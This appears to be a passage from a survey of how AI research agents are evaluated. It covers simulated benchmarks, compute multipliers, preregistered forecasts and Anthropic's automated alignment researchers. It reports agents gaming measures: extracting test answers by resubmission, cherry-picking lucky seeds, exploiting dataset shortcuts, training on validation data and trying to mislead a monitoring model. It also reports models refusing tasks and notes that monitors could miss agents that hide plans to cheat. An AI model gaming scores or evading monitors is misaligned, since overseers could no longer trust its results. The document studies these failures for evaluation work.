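Another benchmark, *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), gives agents a failing production system with about 25 controls, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, and 15 experiments to find a repair. An agent passes if it explains the fault and recommends a repair that recovers at least 90% of the best available improvement. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of 54 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. The two GPT models tried the right controls in the right direction in about 90% of worlds, but ran a working repair in only about half. Those failures mostly came from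 missing the right dose or a second control. Across all agents, those that had run a working repair recommended it 95% of the time.

A short script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them repaired 51% of the worlds, compared with 53% for Astra when explanations are left out of the score. The script had an advantage because it kept all its data, while the agents had to rely largely on their own notes. Astra's pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56% when Chen and colleagues let it see its full history, so the standard score partly measures note-taking. Still, a tester should include a simple script in any such comparison, because a system that can't beat one has not shown much judgement.

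### What a good score leaves open

Simulated worlds narrow the range of possible explanations before the agent starts. *Causal Discovery Bench* lists every relevant variable, and *ACED* also lists every control. Albert has to formulate the rules itself, but it starts with the information that rules exist and that its few instruments can reveal them. Researchers on a real project may never think of the right explanation, or may lack any instrument that could detect it. Data from real projects are also often more misleading. *CausalGame* (2026) criticises BoxingGym and similar benchmarks for leaving out hidden common causes and biased samples, though *ACED* now includes both.

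Mistakes also have minor consequences in a simulator. BoxingGym ignores the resources that experiments use. In other benchmarks, an agent loses only points or part of an artificial budget when it runs an experiment, and a tester can restart the world. An agent that does well by trying many things quickly may do badly when a single experiment takes a month.

As in other benchmarks, the tester also decides what is worth knowing, so an agent can get full marks for discovering how a fictional ecology works without considering whether anyone should study it.

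Even when the agent is given the goal, skill in one simulated task may not carry over to another. *ACED* has a second part in which the agent answers specific causal questions. With the best setup, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90% of the main questions right but passed in fewer than 4% of the repair worlds. Astra led in the repair worlds but scored between 41% and 77% on the questions, depending on the setup. The two parts have different time limits and interfaces, which may explain some of the reversal. Even so, a checker could not have predicted either score from the other.

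None of the benchmark papers described here reports whether scores predict success in real research. Chen and colleagues warn against treating success in their worlds as evidence that a system is ready for real scientific settings. Wiemann and colleagues expect that training could raise scores on their benchmark, but say further work would be needed to establish whether the skill carried over to scientific discovery in general. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) uses subject matter closer to real work, with budgeted experiments on enzymes, biosensors and catalysts.

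A direct test would score the same models in a simulator and on real projects, then correlate the two sets of scores. With 12 models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A strong correlation might arise only because newer models are better at most things, so the tester would also have to check whether simulator scores predict anything about performance on real projects that general ability does not.

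Without such evidence, a checker can learn more from a failure in a simulator than from a success. If a system does not hold other variables fixed in a simulator, where doing so takes little effort, the checker has good reason to look for the same fault in the system's real experiments.

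## Scoring results when a trusted measure exists

Nobody has a list of the true rules on a real research project, but people can sometimes agree in advance on a measure of the result, such as a model's prediction error on text it has not seen. An evaluator who trusts the measure can let the system work and then read the score. Explaining the score is harder, because it may come from well-chosen experiments, from fast and correct code, or simply from more computing time. An evaluator who wants to attribute the score to the system's decisions has to hold the execution fixed and vary only the decision-maker.

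### One Coder for every Researcher

Jaffe and Sherburn had every Researcher leave all implementation to the same Coder, Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The Researcher may be a language model or a human expert, and the Coder is not told which. Researchers can search the web and take notes, but they cannot see the Coder's programs. Because the Coder is always the same, its skill cannot be why one Researcher does better than another, unless some Researchers write descriptions that this Coder follows more easily.

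The monitor that screens experiment descriptions made the same decision as Jaffe and Sherburn on all 30 examples they tested. A second monitor reads the Coder's reports and sends back any that reveal a test score or offer advice.

The eight tasks are new, and their details are secret. They include choosing training text, training small language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. As in the sample project, each Researcher gets 40 hours on one H100, within a limit of 120 hours overall. Only time when the processor is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so a Researcher can think at length between experiments. Researchers see a validation score for everything they submit, but their final result is the score of one chosen submission on a hidden test set.

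For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts had the same Coder and budgets as the models, and they could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's average run is therefore compared with the best of about three experts' attempts, which is a higher standard than a typical expert's attempt.

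After each run, an auditing agent reads all the logs and looks for scores obtained by breaking the task's rules. Jaffe and Sherburn check every submission it flags and discard those that did break them. A third of the discarded submissions had trained on the validation data. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the strongest models, which Jaffe and Sherburn attribute partly to careful design of the tasks and prompts. But the auditor runs on Opus 5.5, which also has the highest score, so that score could include gains from cheating that the auditor failed to flag.

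### From two curves to a compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier, the computing time an expert needs to reach a score divided by the computing time the system needs. Suppose an expert and two models work on the same task for 40 hours, with scores rescaled so that a naive solution gets 0 and the expert's final result gets 1.

| Computing time used | Expert | Model A | Model B |
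| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 hours | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 20 hours | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 30 hours | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.45 |
| 40 hours | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. A model's multiplier is the expert's time to reach that score divided by the model's time. The expert finishes at 1.00 after 40 hours. Model A is stronger and reaches 1.00 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Model B is weaker than the expert and finishes at 0.50 after 40 hours. The expert reaches 0.50 after 10 hours, so Model B's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

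They average the multipliers geometrically, so runs at 2 and 0.5 average to 1. They also report a performance multiplier, which compares final scores regardless of time. It would be 1.5 for Model A and 0.5 for Model B.

The compute multiplier distinguishes poorly between models far from the expert's level. All models that finish below the expert's first submission get the same value, and once a model overtakes the expert, the size of its final lead doesn't affect its value. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4 and Opus 5.0 as additional reference points. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date and convert the result into expert units. The top figures therefore depend on a comparison with Opus 5.0 and an estimate of the ratio between Opus 5.0 and the experts, which varies a lot from task to task.

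A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same processor. This does not imply that a laboratory could use half as many processors, because a longer run gives a researcher more rounds in which to learn from results, while extra processors only allow more experiments per round.

### What the models achieved

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table gives a selection.

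| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% CI) | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

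With the standard set-up, only Opus 5.5 is clearly better than the experts. It refused one of the tasks, as did Fable 5.1, but its multiplier is almost the same (2.25) when every Researcher is scored on the other seven. Its multiplier would also have been between 2.0 and 2.4 if Jaffe and Sherburn had stopped all runs at any point from 10 hours onwards. An evaluator could therefore get a similar ranking of the models with about a quarter of the computing time.

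The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% CI 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold and the performance multiplier rose about 60%.

Both trends can hold because progress slows during a run. In the example above, the expert needed ten hours to get from 0.90 to 1.00, so a model that is only slightly better at that stage can save many hours. A Researcher that reaches expert results in less than half the hours is very valuable to an institution short of computing time, but an institution that wants results its experts could not get in the same 40 hours should expect a much smaller gain.

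None of the models achieved its result by inventing a method. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions as "tuned" (followed an existing recipe), "composed" (combined existing components), "modified" (changed the structure of a component) or "invented" (included a new component). Runs with a multiplier below 0.5 mostly produced tuned submissions, and better runs mostly produced composed ones. No submission counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs.

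The experts did not invent anything either: 20% of their submissions were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. So the absence of inventions may reflect the tasks as much as the models, since 40 hours on one processor is probably better spent combining known methods than looking for new ones. The scores are good evidence that a model can choose among known methods and combine them, but they give no evidence about whether it could find a new one when those fail.

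Good scores can also hide bad habits. Fable 5.1 got an estimated multiplier of 1.72 even though it rarely repeated experiments, put several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway. The experts, by contrast, usually changed one thing at a time. The hidden test set penalises a Researcher for picking a submission because of a lucky validation score, but only if the choice turns out badly.

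Thinking does not count towards the 40 hours, so a Researcher can also think more in order to run fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Under this rule, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as in its normal runs, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement, and the total cost rose by 53%. If an evaluator compares two systems on experimental computing time alone, a difference between them may therefore reflect how long each was allowed to think.

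### Whether the split distorts the score

A Researcher that cannot see the code might miss things a scientist would notice while programming. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent, on all eight tasks with the same budgets. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it only directed the Coder. The ratio of the split multiplier to the single-agent one is 1.05 (95% CI 0.69 to 1.67), which gives no sign that the split makes models look worse, though a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

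The single agent ran about three times as many training runs as the split system but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase random improvements in the validation score. It also cost about half as much, $101 per run compared with $190. Testing a complete system as a single agent saves money if evaluators only want to know how good it is. The split is worth the extra money when they need to know whether the decisions or the programming explain the result.

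This check covered only one model, and the Coder was the same model on a lower reasoning setting. It also does not show whether the split held back the human experts. They asked a median of 28 questions per run about what the Coder was doing, while the models that asked anything asked a median of four. The monitor rejected more than five of the experts' descriptions per run, mostly for being too vague, compared with about one every two runs for Opus 5.5. Rejections used no computing time and became rarer as the experts gained practice, so Jaffe and Sherburn do not consider them clear evidence of a handicap. But if working through a Coder was harder for people than for models, the experts' scores are too low and the models' multipliers are too high.

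### Varying the strategy instead of the model

An evaluator can also keep the model fixed and vary the program that directs it. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents that all ran on GPT-5.4. Each agent kept its own strategy for generating ideas, choosing what to try next and remembering earlier results, but all six shared the remaining parts, including the code editor and the program that runs experiments. Each agent had 100 experiments to improve an established method, on 18 machine-learning tasks with three attempts each, and a hidden test set determined the result.

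The most complex strategy, The AI Scientist v2, hardly beat the simplest, Autoresearch. Autoresearch makes one change at a time, keeps it if the validation score improves and otherwise undoes it. The AI Scientist v2 uses a tree search, keeping several lines of work open and returning to the most promising. On a scale where 1 is the full range of the measure, Autoresearch improved the test score by 0.192 on average and The AI Scientist v2 by 0.193. Another tree-search agent, AIRA, won least often against the other agents.

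Zou and colleagues suggest that the simple strategy does well when many small changes help, and gets stuck when few do. They built a seventh agent that starts with the simple strategy and branches out once it stops making progress. Its score of 0.208 fits this explanation. But they designed it after seeing the other agents' results on these 18 tasks and tested it on the same tasks, so its small advantage could disappear on new ones.

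They also recorded 12 measures of how each agent worked and correlated them with the final improvement across all 324 runs.

| Measure of the process | Correlation with final improvement |
| --- | --- |
| Average of the best improvement so far, over all steps | +0.78 |
| Step at which the agent first beat the baseline | −0.29 |
| Number of independent directions its changes took | −0.14 |
| Greatest distance of its code from the starting code | +0.12 |
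| Variety of solutions tried | +0.01 |
| Tokens used | −0.01 |

If such measures predicted success, a checker could use them to judge a project before the result was known. The evidence that they do is weak. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the highest correlation is partly circular, because an agent's average improvement over a run depends on its final improvement. Pooling the tasks probably also raises the correlation. Every agent improved a lot on a task about making models forget information (at least 0.79) and hardly at all on one about privacy (at most 0.054). This difference between tasks would produce a strong correlation even if early progress did not distinguish good agents from bad ones.

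The correlations for direction and distance are very small, and their p-values (0.011 and 0.039) are above the threshold of about 0.004 that a standard correction for testing 12 measures would require. The lack of any link with variety or tokens is still useful to know, since a reviewer might otherwise be impressed by an agent that tried many different things and wrote at length.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested decisions and coding together. They took five recent papers, removed the proposed method from each paper's code and asked agents to beat the remaining baselines, as measured by the papers' own scoring scripts. An agent running on GPT-5 beat the baselines in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks on average. In one run it beat the published solution. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so these results are weak evidence about current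 systems. The causes of failure they list include overconfidence in weak hypotheses, which is a fault of judgement, and trouble coordinating parallel experiments and running out of context, which are largely faults of execution.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researchers

Researchers have also used trusted measures to direct AI systems on open problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This problem resembles people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The main search used the task of predicting which of two chat answers people prefer.

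Wen and colleagues set the measure, the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with true labels − teacher's score)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on true labels 80% and a student trained by the new method 75%, the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. The agents chose the methods, designed the experiments and decided what to try next, and they shared their findings with each other.

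The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. This difference does not isolate the quality of the agents' decisions, because the agents had far more working hours, wrote their own code and were free to invent methods. People also made one of the research decisions behind the 0.97 by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions the agents soon converged on similar ideas, although, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they still reached almost three times the human score.

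The 0.97 is also weaker evidence than a score on a held-out test set, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and saw the test score each time. As Wen and colleagues say, the test set was in effect a validation set. A better test is whether the methods work on other tasks. With some retuning, the best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which Anthropic describes as double the human baseline. Another of the agents' methods reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

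Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore shows that one good method failed to transfer, possibly because of how they implemented it, but it does not show whether the best method would have transferred.

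The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues describe four:

- **Shortcuts in the data.** On mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher.
- **Lucky seeds.** An agent trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the best one and used it to train the next.
- **Reading out the answers.** An agent changed its answer to a single test question and resubmitted. If the score rose, the new answer was right.
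- **Running the code.** Agents that had to judge whether a program was correct wrote tests and ran it.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours. Test questions of a different kind or difficulty did not expose the shortcuts, because the same patterns held in the new mathematics and code questions. Testing the methods on entirely different tasks was more informative, because a shortcut in one dataset is unlikely to exist in another.

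### Ten alignment failures

The follow-up study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had stronger protections. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 choose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. People chose the misbehaviours, the benchmarks, the models to improve and the abilities that training must not damage.

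For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If training raises a model's result from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, the method scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks per failure with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. An agent therefore could not succeed by doing well on only one benchmark. This seems to have mattered, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

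According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then used this hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to study further, so they needed another test that played no part in that choice. They used Petri, a tool in which a language model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and then judges the replies. The chosen methods improved behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

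Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 noisy results. The comparison therefore reflects the benefit of many attempts at least as much as the quality of any one choice.

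Another of their experiments comes closer to varying only the decision-maker. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. Since agents in the first group could abandon the human idea after a fair try, the result mainly suggests that the starting point matters little when a system can easily try something else. Giving agents different starting directions did not help either, although it had helped in the study by Wen and colleagues. The newer agents all began with a survey of the literature, which may have served the same purpose. In a single run without the survey, the improvement on sycophancy fell from 29% to 21%.

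The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions, so they could not extract the answers one by one. They also had to describe each method before seeing its results, and a monitoring model compared the description with the code and blocked forbidden data. A later review of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39. In 26 of these cases, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agent copied a benchmark's format in its training data or tried to mislead the monitor. Only one case, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed.

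The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the reviewing model was also Opus 4.8 and could have missed some cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, since the agents still tend to mention plans to cheat in their written reasoning. Reading that reasoning would not help catch a system that had learned to leave such plans out.

### When the measure is wrong or incomplete

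A good score is evidence for the decisions behind it only to the extent that the measure is right. For example, Chen and colleagues checked general abilities by rejecting any method that significantly reduced a model's performance in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. The methods they report all passed, yet the score for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. With only 200 test prompts, the check could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. If training had made no real difference and the ten comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The comparisons are not fully independent, because some of the failures share a target model, but a real loss is still the more likely explanation.

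The agents did what the measure rewarded. It gave them no reason to prevent losses in instruction-following that were too small for the check to detect, and Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged. They could have made the check more sensitive without new data by comparing each model's answers to each prompt before and after training, since every model answered the same 200.

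Other problems are harder to fix. Anthropic points out that some alignment failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that the methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured. A measure can also lose its value as a test once a system optimises for it. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri had been the independent test in the main study, but here it was the target. A checker would need another measure, not used in the search, to find out whether Sonnet 5 had made the model safer or only better at Petri.

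## Recording predictions and running the rejected options

A score on a trusted measure shows how well a system's choices worked out together, but not whether the system expected its results or whether a rejected option would have done better. A checker can find out both by recording the system's predictions before anything runs, then running the proposals it rejected as well as the ones it preferred. Kanke did this in *rTaste* (October 2026).

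### Committing first, then running everything

Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing, with their code, and let the models choose their own questions. Each model worked on each paper once as a single agent and once as a team with two proposers, a critic and a lead. That made 84 attempts, of which one produced nothing because the model's provider refused the requests. The procedure had six steps:

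1. The agent proposes five small experiments. For each, it registers a hypothesis, a method that a stranger could follow and one event, usually that a single number will pass a fixed threshold. Fixing the threshold prevents the agent from deciding afterwards what counts as success.
2. Once the five experiments are final, the agent states the probability of each event and ranks the experiments by how worthwhile they are. It gives the two separately because a result can be almost certain and still not worth having.
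3. A fresh copy of the same model, which sees only the paper and the five registrations, makes the same forecasts and ranking. If the agent learned something useful from its own reading and searching, it should do better than the copy.
4. A separate executor builds and runs every experiment, including the one ranked last, with the same limits (up to 45 minutes on one processor). It doesn't see the forecasts or the ranking, so it has no reason to take more care over the favourite. The same two executors serve all six models, so a model's weak programming does not count against its ideas.
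5. The checker deletes the executor's results and reruns its code on a new machine. The number from this rerun determines whether the event occurred.
6. Three auditing models, which are not told who proposed an experiment, judge whether it followed its registration, whether the evidence is valid and how valuable it is. They also rank the five experiments by value.

Running the low-ranked experiments is probably the step a laboratory would be most tempted to skip. If it ran only the favourites, nobody could compare them with the alternatives or test the forecasts for the alternatives.

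### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the Researcher in the sample project registers a probability of 0.8 that removing duplicate pages will lower the average loss by at least 0.02. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the loss falls by at least 0.02, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The checker averages these scores over many forecasts, and a lower average is better.

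A forecaster who always says 0.5 averages 0.25. If 37% of events occur, a forecaster who always says 0.37 averages

0.37 × (0.37 − 1)² + 0.63 × (0.37 − 0)² = 0.233.

Forecasters have to beat this figure to show that they can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

Exaggeration doesn't help under this rule. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7. Reporting 0.9 would raise the expected penalty to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

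### What the agents proposed and predicted

The agents in *rTaste* proposed 415 experiments, and the executors produced results for 412. Model judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. An experiment was sound if it followed its registration and gave valid evidence, and new if two models searching the literature found no close earlier work. About three in five proposals from the four larger models met all three conditions, compared with about one in five from the two smaller ones. Teams did slightly better than single agents, but the difference could be due to chance.

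Most of the proposals were unsurprising. Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper with an idea that the reviewing models thought few researchers would have listed. Kanke also had each model list ten follow-up experiments from the paper alone, and 44% of all the proposals matched an experiment on these lists. For one paper, all eight attempts by the larger models began with the same check of the same argument.

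The agents' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192. Kanke compared this with a base-rate forecast, which gave every experiment on a paper the event rate from the other six papers and scored 0.240. Forecasting the overall rate of 37% for every experiment would have scored slightly better, at the 0.233 calculated above, but that rate was known only afterwards. The table compares each agent with its fresh copy and with a constant forecast of the agent's own event rate.

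| Model | Events that occurred | Brier score of always forecasting that rate | Agent's Brier score | Fresh copy's Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.117 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.210 | 0.169 | 0.164 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.236 | 0.189 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.250 | 0.199 | 0.203 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.222 | 0.241 |
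| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.206 | 0.251 | 0.247 |

Astra's score is the lowest partly because its events rarely occurred, which makes them easier to forecast. Opus 5.5 improved on the constant forecast by slightly more than Astra did. Luna did worse than the constant forecast, although that forecast has the advantage of hindsight.

On average, the agents scored 0.006 better than their fresh copies, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. An agent's extra reading therefore gave it no measurable advantage in forecasting its own experiments. This may be partly because each registration had to be complete enough for an executor to follow, which left little that only the agent knew. Averaging the forecasts of all six models, each of which had seen only the paper and the registrations, gave a better score of 0.179. A checker can therefore get a useful second forecast without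 repeating the agent's research.

The rankings were less impressive than the forecasts. The agent's first choice was the auditors' most valued experiment in 38% of attempts, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent had written first did about as well, and so did the fresh copy's first choice. In 47% of attempts, the agent's first choice was the experiment it had written first.

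The experiments written first also tended to be more obvious. The first experiment was on a list of obvious follow-ups in 61% of attempts, and the fifth was in 35%. The registered event occurred for 47% of first choices and 29% of last choices, so the agents may have favoured experiments that were likely to produce the registered event. However, they knew that all five would run regardless of ranking, and an agent might reason more carefully when its ranking determines how the budget is spent.

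### How the threshold changes the pass rate

In the earlier case of four agents testing the same idea, the agent with the strictest threshold failed its own test. Changing only the threshold can have a large effect, even if the experiment stays the same. Suppose a new method truly improves a score by 6 points, and the experiment measures the improvement with a standard error of 2 points. The 95% confidence interval then extends 3.9 points on either side of the measured gain.

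| Registered event | Chance that it occurs | Best attainable average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured gain is above 0 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| Whole confidence interval is above 0 | 85% | 0.127 |
| Measured gain is above 5 | 69% | 0.213 |
| Measured gain is above 8 | 16% | 0.133 |
| Whole confidence interval is above 5 | 7% | 0.067 |

The last column gives the average for a forecaster who knows the exact chance. An agent could therefore raise its pass rate from 7% to almost 100% by rewriting one line of the registration.

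The agents in *rTaste* differed in this way. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol registered an event defined by a bound of a confidence interval in 122 of their 140 experiments, while the other four models did so in 15 of 275. Among sound experiments, these events occurred 22% of the time, and events with a plain threshold occurred 45% of the time. Ranking the models by pass rate would have put GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which set stricter tests, near the bottom.

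The table also shows why forecast accuracy is a poor goal by itself. An agent can get an almost perfect Brier score and learn nothing by registering only predictions that are near-certain to come true, such as that a method already known to work will produce some gain. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a researcher who can predict a result accurately doesn't need to run the experiment. A good researcher would skip the predictable experiments and run the uncertain ones, and so would have a worse Brier score on the experiments they ran than a colleague who chose predictable ones.

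A checker can avoid this problem by having every system predict the results of the same experiments, as Kanke did with the six models, and by separately judging the worth of each system's own proposals. An experiment can have an uncertain result and still not be worthwhile, since measuring a coin flip, for example, teaches little.

### Relying on models for the labels

Language models made all the judgements of soundness, value and novelty in *rTaste*. Two of the three auditors also produced some of the proposals being judged, and all three had the experiments' results when they rated their value. Their judgements may therefore reflect preferences they share with the agents, or experiments that turned out well by luck.

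Kanke used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the auditors agreed with each other. Kappa is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For judgments of research value, kappa was between 0.56 and 0.69, depending on the pair of auditors. For judgments of whether an experiment had followed its registration, it was only 0.09 to 0.32. The two models that judged novelty also agreed weakly (0.27), and one found close earlier work about four times as often as the other.

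In a separate check, another model planted one defect in a copy of each of ten finished experiments. The auditors flagged eight of the ten altered copies and none of the originals. This is encouraging, but with only ten altered copies, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Kanke ran this check on only one of the seven papers.

The Brier scores have a firmer basis, because a number from the rerun determines whether each event counts as having occurred. The executor's result and the rerun gave the same verdict in 403 of the 407 cases where both were available. But a rerun repeats any mistakes in the code, so the checker still depends on the auditors to find them. An institution that used this procedure could have people grade a random sample of the experiments without seeing the models' verdicts, to learn how far to trust those verdicts on the rest.

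### Predicting the results of other researchers' experiments

Forecasts are easier to compare when the forecaster has no part in choosing the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments, some proposed by models and some by people, from earlier runs on four of their tasks. For each experiment, they gave a model the task, the experiment's description and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores, and had it predict the next validation score.

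They scaled each error by how much scores in that run had been changing. Suppose the last three scores were 3.90, 3.80 and 3.84, an average change of 0.07. A prediction that misses the next score by 0.03 has a scaled error of 0.43. They capped errors at 2 so that a few very bad predictions would not dominate the average.

According to Jaffe and Sherburn, models have closed half of the gap between repeating the last score (an error of 0.61) and perfect forecasting (about 0.21), which implies an error of about 0.41. Repeating the best score so far gives a slightly lower error of 0.56, and models have closed about 43% of the gap between that and perfect forecasting. Their error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, but this assumes that progress follows a particular S-shaped curve.

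The sample also leaves out experiments that the Coder failed to implement and those whose descriptions referred to earlier experiments. The results therefore don't show whether a model can predict that an experiment will fail to run, though such predictions would also save computing time.

Predicting which of two ideas will work better is closer to a real choice. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected 1,585 pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The winner was the method that did better on most of the benchmarks. GPT-4.1 picked the winner in 52% of the pairs when it could search for earlier papers, and in 77% after training on 6,000 older pairs.

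The paper describes the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which is slightly unfair. The models compared each pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong. Under this rule, a program that guessed independently each time would be right only 25% of the time. The models are also old, so the 52% is weak evidence about current ones.

On 45 of the harder pairs, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time and the majority vote of five experts 48.9% of the time, a difference of only seven pairs. Picking the best expert on each topic with hindsight raised the experts' accuracy to 60.0%. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgement.

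Outcomes are easier to predict for pairs of ideas from published papers than for pairs from a researcher's own list, because failed ideas are less likely to be published. Wen and colleagues therefore tried the system on 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method. It was right on 21 of them (63.6%); random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), found that smaller models trained for the task did at least as well as leading general ones. It had not yet sufficiently tested whether such forecasts help anyone choose better ideas.

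In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) generated artificial datasets, so that models could not have read about the results, and asked which of three ways of training a small network would do best on each. The leading models answered about 76% of 500 questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Ten human researchers answered 50 of the questions each and averaged 51%, with a best score of 66%. Much of the gap between the best score and the average may be luck, since the best of ten people with a true accuracy of 51% would score about 62% on average.

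The models' overall score does not show that they were much worse at comparing network designs than optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights. When the three options differed only in the optimiser, the leading models answered 85% to 87% of questions correctly. When the options differed only in the design of the network, most leading models fell to around 60% and GPT-6 Astra to 38%, compared with 65% for the best human.

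Ren and colleagues also built pairs of questions with the same options but different datasets. When the two datasets had different winners, the models' accuracy was 46% to 50%. A model that ignored the dataset and gave the same answer twice would score at most 50% on these pairs, because it could get at most one of the two questions right. The models seem to have done nearly that, because they changed their answer on only 6% to 23% of all the pairs. A checker can test a real system the same way, by changing a fact that should reverse its choice and seeing whether the choice changes.

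A simple statistical formula, fitted to examples from the same benchmark, was right on 74.2% of the questions. Much of the best models' accuracy may therefore come from a few regularities, such as which learning rates are too low, though the models had not been trained on these examples.

### Using forecasts to decide what to run

In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), Foster, Al Omari and colleagues tested whether better predictions lead to better research. Their agent wrote programs for machine-learning tasks and had 24 hours on one processor for each task. At each step it wrote 15 candidate programs, and a preference model compared them in pairs to choose which one to run. They averaged the results over 20 tasks, on a scale where 0 is the worst score any agent had achieved and 1 is the best published result.

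| How they chose the candidate | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model read the plans, code and earlier results | 0.711 |
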